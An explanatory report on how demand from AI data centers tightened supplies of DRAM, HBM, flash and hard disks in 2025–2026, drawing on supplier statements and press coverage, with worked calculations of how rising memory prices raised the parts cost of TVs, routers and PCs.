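# How AI demand for memory chips raised consumer electronics prices in early 2026

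## Why AI data centers and household devices compete for the same chips

In the second half of 2025, the world ran short of memory chips, the parts that hold data in phones, computers, televisions, routers and game consoles. The shortage came largely from a rush to build AI data centers, where companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft train and run AI systems. These data centers need far more memory than ordinary computing does, and their owners can usually outbid makers of cheap phones. By January 2026, device makers were warning of higher prices, and some suppliers were advising shoppers to buy early.

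Three companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, dominate the supply of working memory and sell to both AI data centers and makers of household devices. AI servers and phones use different memory parts, but factories make the chips for both on silicon discs called wafers, and each wafer can be used for only one of the two.

### The kinds of memory

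Phones and PCs use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM is fast working memory that holds the app or web page in use and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps the operating system, apps and photos while the device is off. In a PC, the flash is usually in a solid-state drive (SSD). A smart TV needs DRAM to run apps and process the picture, and flash to store its software. A router needs a little DRAM to handle traffic and a little flash to store its operating program.

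DRAM itself comes in several versions.

| Kind of memory | In the household | In the data center |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5, the newer standard DRAM | Recent PCs | Main memory of servers |
| DDR4, the older standard DRAM | Older PCs, many TVs and routers | Older servers |
| LPDDR, low-power DRAM | Phones, thin laptops, portable consoles | Some newer AI servers |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM | Absent from ordinary phones, PCs and TVs | Beside AI processors |
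| NAND flash | Phones, memory cards, SSDs | Very large SSDs |

HBM, the memory used in AI processors, competes with the memory in phones and PCs for factory capacity. Phones and PCs don't contain HBM themselves, though a common explanation of the price rises says they do. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), an analysis from a market-research firm, describes the choice as "a zero-sum game", in which a wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia processor cannot be used to make memory for a mid-range phone. IDC says laptop SSDs lose out too, but the competition there is less direct, since flash is made on different production lines and competes with HBM mainly for clean-room space and investment.

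Memory also has two prices. Large phone and PC makers agree a contract price with a chipmaker for a month, a quarter or longer. Smaller buyers, and large ones who run short, pay the spot price, which traders charge for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily. Contract prices tend to follow later, and they apply to most of the memory in well-known brands' devices. Both markets tightened in autumn 2025. According to the *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that tracks memory prices, owners of spot stock were holding chips back in October. The bulletin of November 19 reported that one chipmaker had stopped quoting contract prices, and that TrendForce expected the chipmaker's next quotes to be higher.

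### From AI orders to fewer chips for phones

AI processors need HBM because ordinary DRAM cannot supply data fast enough, but their servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM and flash. While an AI model works through a long request, it stores intermediate results to avoid computing them again. As these results accumulate, operators move them from HBM to standard DRAM and SSDs. TrendForce reported that SK Hynix gave this as the reason demand was so broad. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that in October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron they would take as much as it could deliver, whatever the price.

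By then, chipmakers had been moving wafers to HBM for some time because it sold for a higher price. According to TrendForce, HBM3E, the generation then in use, still sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025.

Switching production from DDR5 to HBM reduces the total memory a factory can make. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives HBM a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5", meaning that the wafer area used for one gigabyte of HBM could have yielded three gigabytes of DDR5. This is partly because HBM needs larger chips, according to TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025). The layers of an HBM stack also need room for the connections that run through them, and one faulty layer can spoil the whole stack. If a factory that processes 100 wafers switches ten of them from DDR5 to HBM, its DDR5 output falls by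 a tenth, and the HBM it gains holds only as much data as about three wafers of DDR5. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation of HBM, and by June 2026 it put the figure at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026).

Outside estimates give a slightly lower figure. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 HBM used about 18 percent of DRAM wafers and supplied about 8 percent of the bits, the units in which the industry counts memory. The other 82 percent of wafers supplied 92 percent of the bits, so HBM used about 2.5 times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM. TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2027, 30 percent of the wafers for 13 percent of the bits, implies a ratio of about 2.9. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relayed a similar estimate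 of wafer share from the newspaper Commercial Times, which put HBM and the graphics memory GDDR7 together at nearly 20 percent of DRAM supply in 2026, counted in wafers.

HBM alone explains only part of the shortage. TrendForce expected HBM's share of wafers to rise from 18 to 22 percent during 2026, which would cut the share left for everything else by about 5 percent. But total output was growing. Micron expected the industry to ship around 20 percent more DRAM and NAND in 2026 than in 2025, while IDC expected supply to grow by 16 percent for DRAM and 17 percent for NAND. The shortage arose because orders grew faster than production, and many of those orders were for ordinary DRAM for servers.

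In the third quarter of 2025, the large cloud companies began to stock up on server DDR5 and plan purchases for 2026 and 2027, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). The price of server DDR5 then rose so much that some suppliers moved capacity back toward it. TrendForce later estimated that by the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of 64-gigabyte server modules was bringing in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. This did little to help PC and phone buyers, because in spring 2026 suppliers were still shifting DRAM capacity toward HBM and servers, and flash capacity toward data-center SSDs, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*.

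Servers also compete with phones more directly, because some use LPDDR, the type of DRAM in phones. Micron builds server modules from LPDDR because they draw a third of the power of standard modules. In December 2025 it was sending customers samples of a 192-gigabyte module. The average smartphone had 8 gigabytes in mid-2025, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so one module holds as much memory as 24 phones.

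Cheaper and older designs faced a different problem because memory makers were phasing out DDR4. Micron's newest production processes make DDR5, LPDDR5 and HBM, but not DDR4. By June 2025 the company had told its phone, PC, data-center and consumer customers that it would stop shipping DDR4 and its low-power counterpart within two or three quarters. It kept some supply for automotive, industrial, defense and networking customers, which buy small quantities of the same chip for many years. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would end production of one type of DDR4 during 2025, but two people later told Reuters that it had decided to extend production. The Chinese maker ChangXin also ended most of its DDR4 production, according to one source.

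Many household products still depended on the old chips. According to Altium's *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, smaller electronic products often use early DDR4 or even DDR3. Manufacturers cannot swap in DDR5 without redesigning the circuit. By late 2025, the spot price of DDR4 had passed that of newer DDR5 of the same capacity, according to Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil*.

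AI is only part of the reason for the DDR4 wind-down. Micron described it as a routine generational change, and DDR4 made up only a low single-digit percentage of its revenue. Reuters adds that competition from ChangXin in lower-end DRAM had pushed Samsung and SK Hynix toward more profitable products. Device makers were unlucky with the timing, because the industry had planned DDR4's retirement in a weak market that had become very strong by the time it took effect.

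Micron's results are direct evidence that phone and PC makers were getting less memory and paying more for it, although they cover only one supplier over one quarter. In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, the division that serves phone and PC makers shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before, but its revenue rose 13 percent to $4.3 billion. The division's gross margin rose 17 percentage points to 54 percent, slightly above the 51 percent in Micron's core data-center division.

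### How tight supply was by January 2026

DRAM suppliers' stocks shrank sharply in 2025. In late 2024 they held enough finished memory to cover 13 to 17 weeks of sales. That fell to three to eight weeks by July 2025 and two to four weeks by October, according to TrendForce figures that Reuters published. TrendForce's *Record-Low Memory Stock Could Signal Supercycle Ahead, Likely Peaking by 2027* (2025) gives an average of 3.3 weeks at the end of September, as low as in the 2018 shortage. Micron's total inventory was higher, at 126 days at the end of November, presumably because a balance sheet also includes unfinished wafers and materials.

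Some customers had much more memory in stock than others. The laptop maker Asus had about four months' supply in November. Phone makers had less than four weeks' supply, against a healthy level of eight to ten, according to a TrendForce executive cited in TrendForce (2025) in December. She expected stock bought at the old prices to last only into the first quarter of 2026. Phone makers with so little stock have little room to bargain, because they cannot ship phones without memory.

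SK Hynix told investors on October 29, 2025 that its capacity for HBM, other DRAM and NAND was "virtually sold out" through 2026. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the priority for HBM was "creating constraints in the supply of general-purpose memory chips". Sellers have an interest in talking about scarcity while they negotiate prices, but this statement fits the stock figures. "Sold out" meant that every chip had a buyer, including some phone and PC makers, so the shortage hurt companies that had ordered too little and hoped to buy more.

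The largest widely cited number came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On October 1, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to scale up production for Stargate, its data-center project, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Tom's Hardware calculated that this target equaled 40 percent of world DRAM capacity, which was about 2.25 million wafers a month in 2025. News outlets then misreported the target in headlines as a purchase by OpenAI.

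The documents support a weaker claim. Samsung (2025) described its agreement as a letter of intent, and OpenAI's demand as "projected to reach up to" 900,000 wafers. Reuters reported that Stargate would need them by 2029. The 40 percent figure therefore compares the maximum demand projected for 2029 with production capacity in 2025. If capacity kept growing at the 8.7 percent that analysts predicted for 2025, the share in 2029 would be closer to 29 percent. Even so, this one customer's demand would be about twice the world's HBM production at the time of the announcement. But the agreement can have diverted few wafers from the phones and PCs of January 2026. The announcement more likely had its effect by giving every other buyer a reason to secure supply early.

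Micron (2025) announced on December 3, 2025 that it would stop selling Crucial memory and SSDs, which people buy in shops to build or upgrade a PC, after 29 years. Shipments were to continue until the end of February 2026. Sumit Sadana, the company's chief business officer, said that AI data centers had caused a surge in demand and that Micron wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". The exit did not reduce the number of wafers Micron produced, and the company kept selling to PC and phone makers. But Micron had been one of the few chipmakers that sold to the public under its own brand, and people who build their own PCs now had to buy from companies that were themselves short of chips.

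### Why production could not catch up

A new memory factory takes at least two years to build, an executive at a chipmaker told Reuters. After it produces its first wafers, customers must test and approve the chips, and output rises gradually. Micron brought forward its first factory in Idaho and now expects wafers from it in mid-2027. A second Idaho site should be operating by the end of 2028, and one in New York should supply chips from 2030. In mid-2026, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that building a factory and raising its output would take three to five years, and it did not expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, chipmakers can increase output only by fitting more equipment into existing buildings or moving to a process that packs more bits onto each wafer. Most of the growth in 2026 was expected to come from packing more bits onto each wafer.

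To open a factory in January 2026, a memory maker would therefore have had to decide around the end of 2023 to build it, when the industry was in a deep slump. Memory makers had expanded during the pandemic, when people working from home bought computers, and the boom had ended in a glut. Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese producer, went on to lose money for more than ten quarters in a row. As late as November 2024, TrendForce's *Weak Demand Outlook and Rising Inventory and Supply Pressure DRAM Prices Down* (2024) predicted that DRAM prices would fall in 2025. Micron was also cutting back in flash memory, where it expected to end its 2025 fiscal year with 10 percent less wafer capacity than a year earlier.

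This caution is a separate cause from AI, and it outlasted the slump. In September 2025, with inventories at their lowest in seven years, chipmakers were still following their long-term investment plans. The executive who spoke to Reuters feared that new plants would stand idle if the surge passed. Simon Woo, an analyst at BofA Securities, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers were adding capacity "very carefully", mostly for AI, and would raise prices if ordinary memory ran short. IDC (2026) went further in June and called supply "more controlled than constrained". That seems too strong for the months around January 2026, when it was too late for chipmakers to build a new factory in time. It better explains why relief was so far off.

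### Hard disks

Using wafers for HBM does not reduce the supply of hard disks, though shoppers often saw both hard disks and memory listed as scarce. Hard disks record data magnetically on spinning platters, and companies such as Western Digital make them in their own factories.

Hard disks ran short because data centers also need storage. AI companies keep backups, records of their models' output, and text and images collected from the web, and disks remain the cheapest way to store that much data, according to TechRadar. They mostly use nearline disks, which eeNews Europe's *AI Inference Surge Creates Nearline HDD Shortages, SSDs Poised to Benefit* defines as large drives for data that must stay available but isn't needed immediately. Disk makers had not expanded in recent years. The wait for a nearline drive grew from a few weeks to more than a year, according to a TrendForce release that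 I-Connect007 published in 2025. Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, later said that the company was "pretty much sold out" for 2026, with firm orders from its seven largest customers. Households were already a small part of its business, since cloud companies provided 89 percent of revenue in the quarter it reported in autumn 2025, according to its *Earnings call transcript*.

The shortage of hard disks also added to demand for flash. When cloud companies could not get disks, some turned to SSDs, and flash makers stepped up production of 122- and 245-terabyte drives, according to TrendForce's *AI Storage Demand Accelerates HDD Replacement* (2025). The smaller of these contains about as much flash as 950 128-gigabyte phones. Claire Wen, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Nikkei Asia that SSD orders from cloud companies had jumped in late August and early September 2025,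 upsetting a market that had been roughly in balance. She expected demand for flash to exceed supply by more than 10 percent in 2026, compared with less than 2 percent in 2025.

### Replacement cycles and stockpiling

Some of the demand would have come without AI. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which pushed households and offices to replace old PCs. In December, Micron raised its estimate of 2025 PC sales growth from the mid to the high single digits, citing the end of Windows 10 support as one reason. Smartphones also sold better than the industry had expected. In data centers, servers from the 2017 and 2018 expansion were due for replacement, and the new ones needed ordinary DRAM.

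It is hard to say how much of the shortage these replacements caused. Micron raised its estimate of 2025 growth in server sales from 10 percent to the high teens within one quarter, but that figure includes both AI servers and replacements for old ones, and the same cloud companies buy both. The speed of the change suggests that AI was the main cause. Companies know the age of their servers and the end date of an operating system years ahead, but the cloud companies' AI plans changed within months, and Micron attributed the "sharp increase" in demand forecasts to those plans.

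Fear of the shortage then made it worse. A DDR4 seller in Beijing told Reuters that she had set aside 20,000 units to wait for higher prices. Miin Wu, the chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix, warned that customers in a tight market order the same chips from several suppliers, so total orders exceed what they will use. IDC found that phone and PC sellers were also stockpiling devices in the last quarter of 2025 ahead of price increases, and it expected shipments for that quarter to beat its forecast as a result.

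## What suppliers told reporters, and when

Much of what the public knew about the shortage in January 2026 came from people who buy and sell chips. Chipmakers and device makers keep their contracts confidential, and official price statistics come out late, so reporters asked executives, traders and shop clerks what they were seeing. Other outlets repeated the answers for weeks, so January coverage mixed new reporting with claims from the previous November.

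### The reports of late 2025

From October 2025, PC makers and electronics suppliers were visiting SK Hynix's headquarters near Seoul for urgent meetings because they feared a memory shortage would disrupt their 2026 product launches, Nikkei Asia reported in November. An executive at a Taiwanese memory distributor told the publication that the company had begun quoting prices daily because the morning's price no longer held in the afternoon. One American flash maker had raised its prices by more than 70 percent that year, and the distributor could not get extra chips even at the higher price.

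Device makers issued public warnings the same month. Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025) reported on November 26 that Dell and HP were warning of shortages and Xiaomi of price increases, while Lenovo was stockpiling chips. Asus and MSI were also stocking up aggressively, according to Han and Li's *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027*. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese PC shops limit SSD, HDD, and RAM purchases to prevent hoarding* reported at the time that some Tokyo shops had been limiting purchases since the start of the month.

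The broadest report, Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025), came out on December 3 and drew on interviews with almost 40 people, including 17 executives at chipmakers and distributors. Reporters also saw a letter from Samsung to its customers and spoke to clerks at five shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district. Eva Wu, a sales manager at a component trader in Shenzhen, said that distributors' quotes used to last a month but now expired within a day, or even an hour. This matches what the Taiwanese distributor had told Nikkei Asia. In California, Paul Coronado said that his company was selling $800,000 to $900,000 of memory a month from scrapped servers, up from about $500,000 before September. Hong Kong middlemen bought almost all of it for customers in China.

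The claims about the largest buyers are harder to check. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for its account of the cloud companies' open-ended orders to Micron. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Micron did not respond. Samsung would not discuss prices or customers.

### What was new in January

In early January, Samsung executives spoke to reporters at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas. The company's co-chief executive, TM Roh, called the shortage "unprecedented", and memory makers' shares rose on January 5 as investors bet on further price gains, according to Reuters' *Unprecedented Memory Shortage Gives Chipmakers Sustained Boost* (2026). The shortage was already familiar by then, so the remark was news because of Roh's position. Gizmodo headlined its story *Samsung CEO Says What We Already Know About the Memory Shortage*.

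The technology site BGR then told its readers to expect a price jump for their next smart TV. BGR's *A Chip Shortage (And Price Jump) Is Coming* relies on what Wonjin Lee, Samsung's head of global marketing, told Bloomberg at CES, on earlier reports from Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, and on a Micron press release. It contains no interviews of its own. BGR stated its sources' claims more strongly than they had. According to Tom's Guide's *Samsung Galaxy S26 could be more expensive due to RAM shortage*, Lee had said that Samsung would reach a point where it had to "consider repricing our products". BGR presented this as a warning to expect increases across the industry. It also cited a 60 percent rise in some of Samsung's memory prices, which Reuters had reported for server chips. TV prices could still go up, but the article doesn't estimate by how much.

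Better evidence came on January 29, when Samsung and SK Hynix both warned that PC and phone companies would be hit hardest by the DRAM shortage. SK Hynix said on the record that these customers were "having difficulties securing memory supplies", according to Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix warn of squeezed chip supplies for PCs, phones* (2026). In a second report from inside the supply chain that week, Nikkei Asia listed the products that suppliers expected to suffer most and reported that chipmakers were checking customers' orders for hoarding. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) summarized that report on January 30.

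Of the five claims below, all of which were in circulation that January, only the last was new.

| Claim | First reported | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Shops in Japan limit memory purchases | Early November 2025, Tom's Hardware | December 3, Reuters |
| Xiaomi may raise prices | By November 26, Bloomberg | December 3, Reuters |
| Samsung raised server memory prices by up to 60 percent | November, Reuters | After CES, BGR |
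| Chipmakers put customers who squeezed them in the slump last | November, Nikkei Asia | Late January, Nikkei Asia |
| Chipmakers check orders for hoarding | Late January 2026, Nikkei Asia | January 30, TrendForce |

Reprints made the dates harder to follow. On December 28, The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the Reuters investigation under a new headline, *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, so Realme's and Xiaomi's price warnings reached some readers just before the new year.

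The second Nikkei Asia report spread even faster. The financial site ZeroHedge retold it on January 29 and added the mistaken claim that phones and PCs depend on HBM. Climateer Investing's blog post *Memory* (2026) copied ZeroHedge's text the next day. Wallstreetcn's *Money can't buy"! Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix join forces* (2026) also retold the report on January 30, so all of these pages draw on the same set of interviews.

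### Why suppliers expected cheap devices to suffer most

The products on Nikkei Asia's list were entry-level and mid-range TVs, set-top boxes, home routers, budget tablets, smartphones and PCs. Cars were also at risk, because carmakers take longer to test and approve a replacement chip.

A mid-level employee at a memory chipmaker told Nikkei Asia that AI chip developers wanted several times as much memory as everyone else combined, which left the chipmakers no capacity to look after smaller customers. They were least inclined to help those that had "brutally cut prices and slashed orders" when the market was weak, according to the interview in EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*. An unnamed industry executive had said much the same about PC makers in November. Simon Woo, the BofA Securities analyst, expected top brands to pay more but get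 their chips, while small makers of unbranded devices might go without.

The most specific prediction about TVs came from Pua Khein-Seng, chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for controlling flash memory. Pua told Nikkei Asia that demand from AI and servers would keep pushing flash prices up sharply through 2026. He argued that many consumer electronics makers could not absorb the increase, so they would ship fewer devices. He expected serious trouble for TVs and a very hard time for set-top boxes.

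Pua's argument assumes that makers cannot charge more. A company that can raise the price of its TVs can keep buying memory, though it may sell fewer sets. The early figures for TVs were also mild. According to TrendForce figures reported in Tech Brew's *The great RAM grab has begun* (2026), DRAM had risen to 6 or 7 percent of the cost of a TV's parts by late January. TrendForce expected the world supply of TVs to fall by almost 1 percent and forecast a 9.4 percent fall for notebooks. The trade newspaper DigiTimes also thought that phones and notebooks faced more difficulty than TVs, according to a January 20 report relayed by the storage blogger NewMaxx in *Rising memory prices threaten consumer electronics growth* (2026). Pua's argument fits phones better. By December 2026, phone makers around the world were cutting their 2027 shipment targets because of the memory shortage, according to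 Jie's *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens* (2026).

Pua's company, Phison, stood to both gain and lose from the shortage. Large server customers had asked Phison for help securing flash, and Pua described the shortage as a way into the American server market, according to *NAND shortages help Phison to enter US server supply chain* (NewMaxx, 2026). SSDs for businesses made up 30 percent of Phison's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But Phison also has to buy flash, and PC Gamer reported Pua's complaint that the company had too little money and inventory in *Phison CEO says 'both money and inventory are insufficient'*.

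In February, a more dramatic version of Pua's views made headlines. PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers will go bankrupt or exit product lines* was based on a translated summary, posted on X, of an interview with the Taiwanese broadcaster Next TV. PC Gamer said it could not confirm the wording. The Verge asked Chinese speakers to check, and they found that the interviewer had raised the possibility of companies closing and that Pua had largely agreed this could happen if the companies could not get the parts they needed.

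Nikkei Asia also reported in January that some manufacturers were buying old devices stored in company warehouses, removing the memory chips and mounting them on other circuit boards. The practice was then confined to secondary markets, where buyers would accept possible defects. By November 2026 it had spread to new phones. According to *How bad is the memory crunch?* (Moon, 2026), a phone sold new in 2027 could contain memory from a phone that someone else had used for years.

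### Checks against hoarding

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron began asking buyers, including server companies and makers of phones and TVs, who their own customers were and how many chips those customers would use. An executive at a supplier of servers and graphics processors told Nikkei Asia that all three had also asked whether the demand was real.

Device makers had good reason to order more chips than they needed. When prices rise every month, the same chips will cost more later, as ITdaily's *Memory manufacturers to ban hoarding in an attempt to stabilize the market* explains. But if every buyer over-orders, the extra demand pushes prices up further. DIGITIMES's *DRAM prices spike; stockpiling returns under AI-driven supply strain* (2026) lists such buying as one cause of the price spike at the start of the year.

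Stockpiles had also deepened the glut after the pandemic, because customers used them up instead of buying more memory. Memory sales had dropped by almost a third by the end of 2022, and Samsung and SK Hynix later cut production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*.

The checks could slow the rise in chip prices by removing orders for memory that nobody planned to use. That would leave more for small buyers, and chipmakers might be more willing to build factories if they had a more accurate picture of demand. But shoppers could still face higher prices sooner. A phone maker that cannot stock up at today's price has to buy later at a higher one, and may raise its own prices earlier to cover the difference. After the boom, memory prices might also fall less if customers had no stockpiles to use up.

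The chipmakers checked orders separately, though several outlets, including ITdaily, described the checks as joint action. Tom's Hardware corrected its article on this point on February 17. A chipmaker acting alone can question a customer who wants two million chips for one million phones. It is less likely to catch a customer who orders one million from each of two suppliers, because each order looks reasonable. Joint checks would have made such double orders easier to find.

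Contract prices kept surging in 2026 despite the checks, although they might have risen more steeply without them. Chipmakers later found a stronger safeguard in three- to five-year contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. By October, long-term deals covered up to 70 percent of the big memory makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Buyers without such a deal had to compete for the rest.

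### How far to trust the insiders

Suppliers see orders months before the finished devices reach shops, so their accounts were useful in January. But hoarding inflates orders, so suppliers could also overestimate demand. In November, an executive at a component supplier told Nikkei Asia that Nvidia's orders for 2026 were about double those for 2025, but added "If the numbers are real", apparently aware of this risk.

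Unnamed sources are also hard to count. In November, an executive at a Japanese component supplier told Nikkei Asia that buyers could not get memory even if they had the money. In January, an executive at a Japanese component supplier, possibly the same person, told Nikkei Asia that shoppers should buy early and that memory's share of an average PC's parts cost had risen from about 15 percent to almost 40 percent.

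Many of the sources stood to gain from talk of scarcity. A component supplier benefits when customers order early. The think tank CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* notes that chipmakers and their shareholders were profiting from the shortage. On the day Samsung reported that its quarterly operating profit had more than tripled to a record, its memory executive Kim Jaejune told analysts that supply would grow only a little in 2026 and 2027. But Samsung also makes phones and screens, and its shares fell 1.2 percent after it warned of rising costs in those businesses, according to Aaj News' *Samsung sees acute chip shortage persisting, warns of mobiles headwind*.

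The most convincing accounts came from named executives whose companies stood to lose business. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said in November that phone makers were increasingly worried about getting enough memory. Johnson Deng, co-chief executive of Pegatron, which assembles devices for Apple and Microsoft, told investors that DRAM supplies were "hand-to-mouth". Both statements appeared in Nikkei Asia's first report, more than two months before the anonymous warnings of late January.

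Nikkei Asia's January sources expected the shortage to last through 2026 and into 2027, and they were right about 2026. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of October both companies were predicting that it would continue for years. They had investors to reassure, since their shares lost about a third of their value in the three months to late November. Jim Handy, an analyst who runs the research firm Objective Analysis, was less confident. He warned in an interview for *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026) that memory prices could eventually return to their 2024 levels if cloud companies cut their AI spending.

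## How a memory price rise changes the cost of a device

When the price of memory quadruples, the price of a PC rises by a smaller proportion, because memory is only one of its parts. A device's bill of materials lists its parts and the price the maker pays for each. It includes the processor, screen and battery, but leaves out assembly, shipping, advertising and the shop's margin. Outsiders seldom see the whole list, but they more often hear memory's share of the total. In January, for example, a supplier's executive told Nikkei Asia that the share had reached almost 40 percent in an average PC. Anyone who knows the share before and after a price rise can calculate how much more the parts cost in total.

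### From two shares to a price rise

If a PC's parts cost $300 and memory makes up 15 percent of that, memory costs $45 and the other parts cost $255. Suppose the price of memory then rises until it makes up 40 percent of the parts cost. The other parts still cost $255, but that is now 60 percent of the total, so the total is $255 divided by 0.6, or $425. That is $125, or 42 percent, more than before. Memory now costs $170, about 3.8 times its earlier price.

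The same steps work for any device. Let s₀ be memory's share before the rise and s₁ its share afterward, and count the original parts cost as 1. The other parts cost 1 − s₀ both before and after. Since they make up 1 − s₁ of the new total, the new total is (1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁), and:

Rise in parts cost = (1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁) − 1

Memory used to cost s₀ and now costs s₁ times the new total, so its price has multiplied by:

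Memory price multiple = s₁(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s₁))

Memory has become more than 2.7 times as expensive. Its share of the total cost rose 2.7-fold, from 15% to 40%, and the total grew as well.

### TVs, routers and PCs

TrendForce's *Surging Memory, Panel, and Precious Metal Prices Weigh on TV Brand Profitability* (2026) estimated in late January that DRAM had risen from 2.5–3 percent of a TV's parts cost to 6–7 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, DRAM had become about 2.5 times as expensive and the total parts cost had risen by 4 percent.

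Routers appeared to be affected much more. Counterpoint Research's *7-times Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos' Broadband Router, Set-top Box Supply* (February 2026) put memory at more than 20 percent of the parts cost of cheap and mid-range routers, up from around 3 percent a year earlier. For memory's share to rise from 3 to 20 percent, its price has to rise eightfold, which adds 21 percent to the parts cost.

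The PC in the worked example uses the executive's figures, which Climateer Investing reproduced from Nikkei Asia.

| Device | Memory's share of parts cost | Implied memory price | Rise in parts cost | Reported memory price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 2.75% to 6.5% | 2.5 times | 4% | More than 4 times in a year |
| Router | 3% to 20% | 8.1 times | 21% | Almost 7 times in nine months |
| PC | 15% to 40% | 3.8 times | 42% | About 3 times in two quarters |

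Memory prices rose most for routers, but the PC's parts cost rose twice as much as the router's because memory already made up a much larger share of the PC's parts cost.

The router figures fit the reported prices well. According to Counterpoint, memory for broadband equipment became almost seven times as expensive in nine months, while phone memory tripled. A sevenfold rise would take memory from 3 to about 18 percent of a router's parts cost. The reported shares cover a slightly longer period. NCTA, the trade association of US cable companies, says DDR4 prices rose by 700 to 800 percent, or to eight to nine times the old price. Counterpoint probably used its own price data to estimate the shares, so its price and share figures are not independent, and NCTA represents companies that buy routers in bulk. But routers depend on older chips that memory makers were phasing out, so an unusually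 steep rise is plausible.

The TV figures don't match the reported rise in chip prices. In the same release, TrendForce reported that the contract price of a DDR4 chip common in 4K TVs had more than quadrupled in a year. A fourfold rise would take memory from 2.75 percent to about 10 percent of the parts cost and make the parts 8 percent more expensive overall. Price rises for other parts could have held memory's share down, but they would have had to exceed 60 percent to explain the gap. Brands were more likely still using chips they had bought earlier. TrendForce's later *Global TV Shipments Hit a Post-Pandemic High for the Same Period* (2026) supports this explanation. It put memory at 10 percent of the production cost of a 65-inch TV in the first quarter, up from 2–3 percent. That implies memory prices had risen to about 4.3 times their earlier level, so the 4 percent rise in parts cost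 was only part of the increase TV makers were about to pay.

Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce data in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. On February 2, TrendForce (2026) forecast that PC DRAM contract prices would at least double in the first quarter of 2026. Together, these increases would make PC DRAM about three times as expensive as in the summer of 2025, which would raise a 15 percent share to about 35 percent. The share would be lower for a PC with an SSD, because flash prices were rising more slowly. The executive's "almost 40%" therefore seems high for an average PC in January, though a maker paying spot prices could already have reached it.

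HP's own figures are a better test, because the company knows what it pays. In its February earnings call, HP (2026) estimated that memory and storage would make up roughly 35 percent of its PC parts cost for the fiscal year ending in October, up from the 15 to 18 percent it had reported a quarter earlier. By the August–October quarter, the share was "closer to 40 percent", according to HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, quoted in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026). The executive's figure was therefore a good guide to where PC costs were heading, but HP, one of the world's largest PC makers, took at least six more months to reach it. The rise from 15 to 18 percent to about 40 percent implies that HP was spending 3.0 to 3.8 times as much on memory and storage per PC, and that its parts cost had risen by 37 to 42 percent.

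### How the shares can mislead

Most published figures for memory's share of a device's cost are estimates. Analysts take the device apart, identify the components and estimate the price of each without seeing the maker's invoices. When the starting share is small, rounding it can greatly change the calculated price rise. The price of the memory in the 65-inch TV rose to 5.4 times its earlier level if memory started at 2 percent of the TV's cost, but only 3.6 times if it started at 3 percent.

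Memory's share of the cost of parts also varies by model. For a 32-inch TV, TrendForce reported that it rose from 6–7 percent to 15 percent over the same period, which implies that memory prices rose to only 2.5 times their earlier level. Small sets may use different chips, or the estimates may be rough. A single percentage for all TVs would hide that parts for the 32-inch set became about 10 percent more expensive, compared with 8 percent for the 65-inch set.

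The formulas also assume that the maker changes nothing else. In February, though, HP was introducing PCs with less memory and looking for cheaper versions of other parts. Suppose memory quadruples in price and a maker fits half as much. Its spending on memory only doubles, and memory's share of the cost rises from 15 to 26 percent. The formula then gives a doubling of the memory price, although the price has quadrupled. Cheaper screens or casings have the opposite effect, because they raise memory's share even if memory prices don't change. The formula measures spending on memory per device relative to spending on everything else.

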